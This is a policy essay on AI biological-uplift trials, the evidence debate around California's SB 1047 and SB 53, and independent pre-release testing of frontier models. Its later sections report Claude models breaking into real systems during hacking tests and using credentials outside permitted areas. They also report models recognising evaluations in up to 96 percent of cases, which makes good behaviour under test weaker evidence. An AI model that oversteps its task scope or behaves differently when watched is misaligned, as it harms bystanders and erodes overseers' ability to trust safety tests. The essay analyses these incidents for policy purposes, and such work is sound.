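The laboratory trial is the best evidence about an untrained person working alone, but its design made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. A real attacker would have none of these advantages and would also have to avoid being caught.

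Other features made it harder. The participants were ordinary volunteers with a fixed eight weeks, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. An attacker could take longer, learn to use the models well and choose an easier project. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The Cambridge trial gives this argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But few of the same novices managed the later steps.

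The written trials may be more informative about people who already have laboratory skills but lack knowledge of a particular field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, notes that uplift may vary with what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The biologists in Anthropic's written trial were such people, and AI helped them significantly. None of the trials above tested trained biologists in a laboratory with and without AI. This is a serious gap because they need the least help to become dangerous.

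### The 2024 assurances in hindsight

The later trials suggest that the reassuring conclusions of 2024 were probably right about novices and the models of the time. If the much stronger models of mid-2025 gave beginners only modest help in a laboratory, GPT-4 probably didn't help them much. The OpenAI and RAND studies reached their conclusions without enough evidence to establish them.

Later results give less support to the early low-risk findings when trained people do written work. OpenAI found that biologists with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher, but it could not rule out chance. Two years later, biologists with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher on a harder written task. The models and tasks were different, so this does not prove that the earlier gain was real, but it makes "mild uplift" a more plausible reading of OpenAI's result than "no uplift". NTIA's July 2024 statement that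 no current model offered uplift looks less well supported now than it did then.

The assurances did not hold for later models on written tasks. Anthropic's small trial of Claude Opus 4 suggested as much in May 2025, 16 months after OpenAI published its study. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

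These are a developer's judgements, and no published laboratory trial confirms them. The only large trial found no clear benefit for novices, though it used models more than a year older, and there is no laboratory evidence from after mid-2025. If the 2024 studies could not establish safety, then written tests and expert opinion cannot establish practical danger either.

This bears directly on SB 1047, because no model above the bill's main threshold existed when legislators voted on it. The Cambridge trial did include GPT-4.5, which outside estimates place above that threshold, but there is no separate result for it because participants could switch freely between models. A legislator who voted against the bill because current models were harmless would have been roughly right about the models then on sale. However, their harmlessness did not predict how much written help the next generation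 would give, and it is still unknown whether it predicted how much practical help that generation would give.

### Who has used the laboratory result

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing advanced AI. But no lawmaker or lobby group is known to have cited the Cambridge trial for or against a particular rule. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws a month after the results came out, but at most the request and the finding separately supported the same position.

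Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew policy conclusions from it in a post for METR (2026). He wrote that the result suggested a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests, and that several people had lowered their risk estimates because of it. But he warned policymakers against relying on such trials alone, because participants may not get as much out of a model as people eventually will. He wanted companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters take months to develop.

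Righetti proposed new trials about every six months to keep the evidence from becoming outdated. Developers released four new frontier models while the Cambridge trial was running, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a large AI company, and adding another model to an existing trial would be cheap. Under this plan, developers would run quick tests at each release and tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial gave a bad result. Righetti acknowledged that this works only if a release can be reversed, so it would not protect the public from a dangerous open-weight model.

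A Forecasting Research Institute survey measured how much the result should change people's minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists' predictions, 30 and 40 percent, were the furthest from the actual result.

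The forecasters also estimated the chance that an outbreak caused by people, accidentally or deliberately, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Among the 65 who then learned the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. These are opinions about a very rare event, and individual estimates varied widely. But they suggest that well-informed people treated the trial as modest good news, and that most of their concern about an outbreak did not depend on it.

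An opponent of regulation could still fairly cite the trial, for example against a claim that chatbots had already enabled any novice to make a virus. Anyone who did so should expect questions about its funding, because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design. Because the researchers registered the trial in advance and used blind assessment, the Forum's involvement is unlikely to have affected the result. The researchers concluded that policy on biological risk "cannot be a static determination based on current models" and needs continuous testing of people working with AI in real laboratories, which does not favour holding off on regulation.

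## Whether missing evidence of harm is a reason not to regulate

Lofgren and Newsom saw thin evidence as a reason to reject a bill that would have required testing, while the Cambridge researchers thought it called for more testing.

### The case for waiting

On 24 September 2024, five days before the veto of SB 1047, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement that people on both sides have since cited. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They warned that significant legislation might do more harm than good if its drafters did not clearly understand the risks. They did not define "highly committal", but it most naturally means rules that are expensive to obey or hard to undo.

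Such a rule could miss its target in biology. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack, along with research on biological design tools. They concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. They also noted that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A law aimed at chatbots does not address those other steps. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, because a computing threshold tends to miss specialised biological models, which take much less computing power to train.

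Peppin and colleagues advised policymakers to develop better accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and not to mandate assessments that lack rigour. Their advice against weak assessments is the best objection to mandatory testing, because a bad test can take up a safety team's time and give false reassurance.

Early rules can also be hard to change. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The training thresholds in California's and New York's laws do not count this extra computation, and only the legislature can change California's threshold. Rules written with large companies in mind can also burden universities and open-source projects, as Li and Mozilla argued in opposing SB 1047.

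Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), arguing that the United States should depart from its existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He wrote that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but later warnings could still be correct. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations.

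Casado presented his position as the view of leading academics, apparently meaning the September statement. He applied the high standard set by Bommasani and colleagues to any new rule for AI, but they had set it only for highly committal policy. They supported transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of capable ones, and wanted an early-warning system "as soon as possible". At an event reported by Fortune (2024), Casado acknowledged his own interests, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

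The biology review has limits too. Three of its four studies involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, and one had no internet-only group for comparison. Like RAND, Peppin and colleagues inferred no meaningful increase in risk from "no statistically significant uplift". In their table of obstacles, they rate the barrier to making a known virus as only medium, since it takes common cell-culture skills and basic equipment. They drew no conclusion about future models, and wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk.

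### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), published two months after the review, argues that poor understanding of AI risks is a reason to pass some kinds of rule rather than delay them. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the review. The two papers are compatible, because a person can believe that existing models add little to the danger and still want a law that requires companies to assess the risks of future ones.

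Much of the evidence comes from the companies that a law would regulate, and they choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Bengio and colleagues write more generally that developers know how their models performed in internal tests and what safety problems arose, while outsiders often do not. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets or security, but independent researchers cannot fill the gap by building their own leading models, because each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

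Companies may also have a reason not to produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. If AI developers follow such advice, a legislature that waits for written evidence may not get it unless the law requires developers to produce it.

According to Casper and colleagues, the academics' statement did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included Pineau of Meta and Li, a co-founder of World Labs. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not refute the statement's argument. The statement also supported transparency rules that could have applied to Meta.

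Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They print a sentence from Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but someone who honestly found the evidence weak would write much the same way. By 1965 there was also extensive evidence that smoking killed people, whereas nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack made possible by a language model. Since 2025, several AI companies have also published warnings about their own products. The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

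Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The 96 experts who wrote the first *International AI Safety Report* finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio (2025) added a note to the report saying that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Legislation is much slower. SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026, about three years after the release of the models in the OpenAI and RAND studies.

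A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even with a true failure rate of 28 percent per mission, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. For the same reason, a few years without an AI-assisted biological attack does not rule out a small yearly chance of one. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that finding no risk in expert tests for dangerous behaviour does not imply that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

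Taken too far, this reasoning would justify any rule against any imagined danger, since no record without harm would ever be long enough to rule the danger out. It therefore needs some limit on what a government may do when it has little evidence.

### Restricting AI and finding out about it

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence.

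"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 objectives for rules that would help identify and study AI risks, including registration of the most advanced models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count, the United States had fully met only one of them in February 2025, which was to have a government AI institute. California has since required several of the others.

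A rough calculation illustrates why the kind of rule matters so much. A rule is worth having if:

chance of a disaster × share of disasters the rule prevents × damage > cost of the rule

Suppose that a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the level at which SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic, and that testing a model would prevent half of such disasters. If the test costs $1.9 million, as the Cambridge trial did, it is worth its cost when the chance that the model leads to a disaster is above about 0.4 percent. Suppose also that a ban on the model would prevent every such disaster but cost the developer and users $500 million. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance is above 50 percent. If a study lowered the estimated chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, the test would still be worth its cost and the ban still would not.

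These figures are illustrative, and a legal duty costs more than one trial because it also requires staff, lawyers and time. If the full cost were $20 million, the test would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 4 percent, so the 1 percent estimate would be a reason not to require it. The test also prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. The cost of a testing duty and the poor quality of the tests are therefore better arguments against it than a low-uplift finding.

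The relevance of a sound finding of low uplift varies with the rule:

| Rule | Effect of the finding on the case for the rule |
|---|---|
| Ban or limit on releasing the tested model | Weakens it considerably |
| Limit on later models of similar ability | Weakens it, if someone can show that they are similar |
| Limit on more capable later models | Weakens it only slightly |
| Duty to test each new model | Weakens it only slightly, since a test produced the finding |
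| Duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers | Hardly affects it |

A developer's finding that its model poses little risk could count fully against a law only if the law covered just that model or expired before stronger ones arrived. SB 1047 did neither. It banned unreasonably risky releases and also required testing. Weak evidence of harm was a reasonable ground for objecting to the ban, but a poor one for rejecting the testing requirement.

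Process rules can still be burdensome. One of the 15 objectives would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. That could decide who pays after an accident, so companies would reasonably treat it as a liability rule. Casper and colleagues accept that information gathered under process rules could lead to stricter laws, but reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That reply is convincing for a public register, but less so for a rule that gives plaintiffs evidence directly.

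The academics and their critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want developers to disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study of which models to cover and what companies should report, and wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind existing computing thresholds. Casper and colleagues would legislate first and accept that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. More researchers have since called for disclosure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, states that policymakers can greatly help research by establishing "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

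### Rules that start at a threshold

A legislature can also pass a restriction now that takes effect only when a model reaches a measured level of danger. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the basic form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. A low-uplift finding is not an argument against such a rule, because it only means that the restriction has not yet taken effect. The paper accepts that the most powerful models of 2024 were not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks.

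Thresholds also let people who disagree about future risks agree on a response. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. A sceptic who expects no dangerous model for decades loses little by accepting a restriction that starts only when one appears.

A legislature writing a rule has to choose what happens when a test gives no clear answer. Bengio distinguished frameworks that require protections when new evidence of risk appears from those that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success. The Cambridge trial's pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling. Given that result, developers could release the models without extra protections under the first kind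 of framework but could not release them under the second.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's pre-set capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company that is unsure can choose to pay for extra precautions, but a regulator that imposes the cost on other companies will have to justify the decision to them, and perhaps to a court.

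Someone must also do the measuring, and others must believe the result. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. They add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even an honest developer can miss a dangerous ability. A less scrupulous one could choose an easy test or stop testing before finding the model's full ability. If the law restricts models above a threshold but does not require testing, a company may be better off not testing its models.

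A threshold rule therefore needs to be paired with a testing duty. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models developers must test, and the test results to decide which models need restrictions. Casper and colleagues defend computing and cost thresholds for choosing which models to test, as perhaps the only workable substitute until governments can evaluate models well themselves. A mistake in that choice would usually make a company run some unnecessary tests, while a mistake about the results could keep a useful model off the market or allow the release of a dangerous one. Small biological models would still escape testing unless the law covered them separately. For the models it did cover, the rule would be only as reliable as the test results, so independent checks of those results would matter a great deal.

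## Whether low-risk findings reduced outside checking of models

Outsiders can correct a developer's assurance only if it has not already discouraged them from checking. An assurance could reduce outside checking in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

| Possible effect of an assurance | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers drop a duty to test models or submit to audits | Lawmakers or their staff give the finding as a reason |
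| A developer tests or publishes less for a model it rates below a threshold | Reports on such models are shorter, later or missing, and the developer gives the rating as the reason |
| Outside testers get less access | Developers refuse access to models they rate as safe but grant it for riskier ones |
| Journalists and officials ask fewer questions | News coverage, hearings and requests for information fall after a reassuring result |

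The assurances from 2024 and 2025 were mostly about uplift, while many from 2026 are about *alignment risk*, the danger that a model will itself act against its developer's intentions. The same outside bodies check for both.

### Legal duties that lawmakers dropped

California has neither the yearly audits nor the ban on unreasonably risky releases that the vetoed bill SB 1047 would have introduced. It passed SB 53 instead. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "vague" or "absent" on seven of ten principles of AI governance and "partial" on the other three. SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance.

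The loss of outside checking is therefore real, but little evidence connects it to low-risk findings. Although Lofgren cited such findings, Newsom mentioned none in his veto message. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 after developers had begun to issue warnings.

A developer's opinion of its own risk may matter more under SB 53 than it did in the debate over SB 1047. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a large company could comply while doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company writes the safety framework that the law holds it to, so a low estimate of risk can directly reduce its legal obligations. The law's ban on misleading statements helps only if someone discovers that a statement is misleading. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers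 and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the law, which doesn't require audits, relies heavily on informal checks that a developer's assurance of low risk might weaken.

### Models below the frontier

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". This is direct evidence that a developer published less about a model because it judged the model to be below the frontier. The reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument for open weights. But without a report, outsiders had to take the company's word that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the ways that matter for safety.

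Other developers have published reports on models they judged to be behind the frontier. Anthropic released a full report on Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, although it judged that the model did not advance its capability frontier. The company rated the model's alignment risk very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Readers would not have learned of that increase if Anthropic had followed OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1.

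A published report on one model can rely partly on an earlier finding about another, so a mistake in the earlier finding can affect both. In July 2026 Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

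Low-risk findings cannot explain some gaps in disclosure. When Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025, they found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risk, so these companies had given no reassuring result that could have made further testing seem unnecessary. Ho and Berg also found that the biology section of OpenAI's report on o3 was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. Yet OpenAI was warning by then that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known threats, so it published less as its own estimate of the risk rose. Haste is a more likely explanation, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes companies writing these reports on "aggressive commercial schedules", with testers under intense time pressure.

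### Whether published tests support their conclusions

Outsiders can check a report's conclusion only if the report explains how the developer reached it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Each of 16 of the standard's 23 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question from a test, full details of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

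Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much such omissions can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that one o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three.

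Critics who examined the companies' reasoning found similar problems. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish strong test results without explaining why those results indicate safety. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of o3, which did well on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model below the High threshold without explaining how it reached that conclusion.

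Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. But Ho and Berg argue that this cannot explain every omission. In Anthropic's trial of attack plans for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and the company set one of its danger levels at five times that score, or 125 percent. Readers could not tell whether such a score was possible, because Anthropic had not published the range of the scale. Publishing that range seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

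A low risk rating does not seem to make a report less complete. If it did, reports that found higher risk should be more complete than reassuring ones. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, while the report on Claude Opus 4, which was released with stricter safeguards, met 11 of 23. The best figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19. Ho and Berg ranked the companies differently, crediting Anthropic with ten biology tests to OpenAI's four and with more detail on each. Three reports are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that completeness depends more on a company's reporting habits than on its risk rating for a particular model.

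A broader measure of openness has also fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The index covers much more than safety tests, and its average can change when the questions or the companies do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index attributes this to a shared incentive to avoid a low score and the lack of any strong incentive to earn a high one, which is a commercial explanation that does not involve risk ratings.

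Publishing a finding also lets others criticise it, as Marcus did with OpenAI's 2024 statistics and the Center for AI Policy did with Meta's trial of Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues even published a result unfavourable to Amazon. A developer that publishes an assurance with its supporting data invites more checking than one that publishes nothing, so the danger lies in publishing conclusions that outsiders cannot examine.

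### Who can test models before release

Government institutes have done much of the outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work covered hacking, chemistry and biology. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to four models, including a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5.

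AISI's access to unreleased models became uncertain in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had access. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies were expected to keep new models from the institute. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, and AISI later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos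 5.2.

The administration's request fits the timing of AISI's loss of access much better than developers' assurances of low risk do, although neither company has confirmed that the request was the reason. If assurances had been the cause, developers would have withheld the models they considered safest. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 just after raising its estimate of alignment risk, and it described the model as having the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. METR still tested Mythos 5.1 from outside, so Anthropic had not rejected external testing in general.

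The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position than AISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its own offices.

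In August the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) described it as voluntary and aimed at hacking. Such a framework would do little to check claims about biological uplift. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

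As of early December 2026, access stands as follows:

| Tester | Access before release | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK government) | Voluntary; missed Mythos 5.1 but tested Mythos 5.2 | Publishes its own reports |
| CAISSI (US government) | Voluntary | Has stopped publishing |
| METR (nonprofit) | By agreement with each developer | Publishes its own reports; developers also describe its findings |

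Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model, so Reflection AI could compare Beam with 12 others. A developer's assurance of low risk therefore cannot stop determined outsiders from testing an open model. However, most of this testing happens only after release.

Outside testing does not always give the public an independent check on a developer's claims. Ho and Berg noted that some outside evaluators had published results without naming the models they tested, so readers could not compare the results with what a developer had claimed. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for better reporting, finds that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. A statement that outsiders tested a model therefore offers little reassurance unless the public also knows who they were and what the developer allowed them to do.

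### What outside checks added in 2026

In August 2026 AISI reported on a hacking test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched on internet access, as it normally did then, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

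The test revealed behaviour relevant to any claim of low alignment risk, but it also harmed people who had no part in it. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Outside testers need secure facilities as well as access to models, which is another reason the size of their budgets matters.

Preparing for outside review also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own investigation. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering files to share with METR, staff found another set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

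Anthropic cited the incident disclosures as its reason for raising its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Some of those disclosures were its own, so AISI's report was not solely responsible for the change. Even so, it shows that a developer can revise an assurance when new evidence comes out.

Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside the permitted area in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the model more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

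In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in its separate test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Such suspicion makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had listed among its limitations that such awareness might be "more prevalent than we believe", and AISI's result is direct evidence on that point.

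AISI's tests gave a reason to be less confident in the low rating, and Anthropic's count of rule-breaking could not provide such a reason. But the 96 percent figure does not refute the rating. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it can do either without changing its behaviour. AISI also ran different tests from the one that produced the 3.1 percent figure, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

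Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these reports, also used outside information to judge an assurance about Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biology threshold, and tentatively agreed with the low rating for alignment risk. But he rejected the company's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for AI-driven research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. On biology, he asked how high a score would have changed Anthropic's verdict. Reed and colleagues had looked for the same information in reports from 2025 and not found it.

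### Questions from journalists and officials

Some news outlets, such as Quartz, treated the early findings as settling the matter. But Marcus and Walsh had both published criticisms of the OpenAI study by the end of March 2024, so the reassuring coverage did not end the discussion. Telling whether attention fell would require counting articles or official inquiries before and after such findings, which nobody seems to have done.

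By late 2026, American officials were asking more questions. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In August, members of Congress had asked why the government's testing centre no longer published its reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith". On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

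These demands followed a summer of reports about AI agents breaking into real systems. They are good evidence that earlier assurances had not permanently stopped officials from asking questions, but weak evidence about how assurances affect officials when nothing alarming is happening. Officials who ask more questions after bad news may well ask fewer after good news. A fair test would compare periods after reassuring results with similar periods when developers published nothing.

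### Separating assurances from other causes

Nobody can observe the debate over SB 1047 as it would have gone without the OpenAI and RAND studies. Other influences could have produced much the same outcome:

- **Commercial interest.** Testing takes time and can delay a launch, and audits cost money. Ho and Berg noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. That incentive exists even if a company has never published a reassuring finding.
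- **Federal politics.** The administration opposed most binding rules, asked developers to keep models from a foreign institute and then changed its mind. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.
- **Competition with China.** Officials who fear falling behind have a reason to avoid delays however dangerous they think the models are.

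Assurances may also combine with these pressures. A company that wants to launch quickly can use a low rating to justify skipping a test, and an official who already opposes regulation can use it to defend that position. In either case, the rating might affect the outcome without being the main reason for it.

Researchers could compare models from the same company that score just above and just below a risk threshold. These models should need similar checks, whereas a company has good reason to test a much stronger model more thoroughly. If the models below the threshold regularly got fewer tests, later reports or less time with outside testers, the rating itself would be the likely cause. Researchers would need many such pairs, along with the scores and dates that reports often omit.

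Another approach is to compare changes over time. In 2025 three developers raised the ratings of their strongest closed models, while makers of open-weight models continued to report low risk. The estimate would be:

effect of a higher rating = change in checking for models with raised ratings − change in checking for models whose ratings stayed low

Suppose that outside testers' time with the closed models rose from 10 days to 16, and their time with the open models rose from 10 to 13. The estimated effect would be three days, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful here because closed models also gained new abilities and faced different political pressures.

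Internal records would be more direct evidence. A company's release memos might show whether staff cancelled a test because of a low rating or because of a deadline. Drafts of Newsom's veto message, with his advisers' notes, might show whether anyone relied on an uplift study. For access, the most useful record would be a public log of each outside tester's request, listing the model version, the dates, whether safeguards were on, what the tester could publish and the reason for any refusal. A log for September 2026 would probably settle why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

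A regulator could also choose models for outside testing at random, regardless of their developers' ratings. This would measure how often outside testers disagree with a low rating, which matters more for safety than whether the rating reduced scrutiny in the past. It would also make it much harder for developers to avoid checks by rating their own models as safe. Access would have to be mandatory, because otherwise a developer could decline whenever one of its models was chosen.
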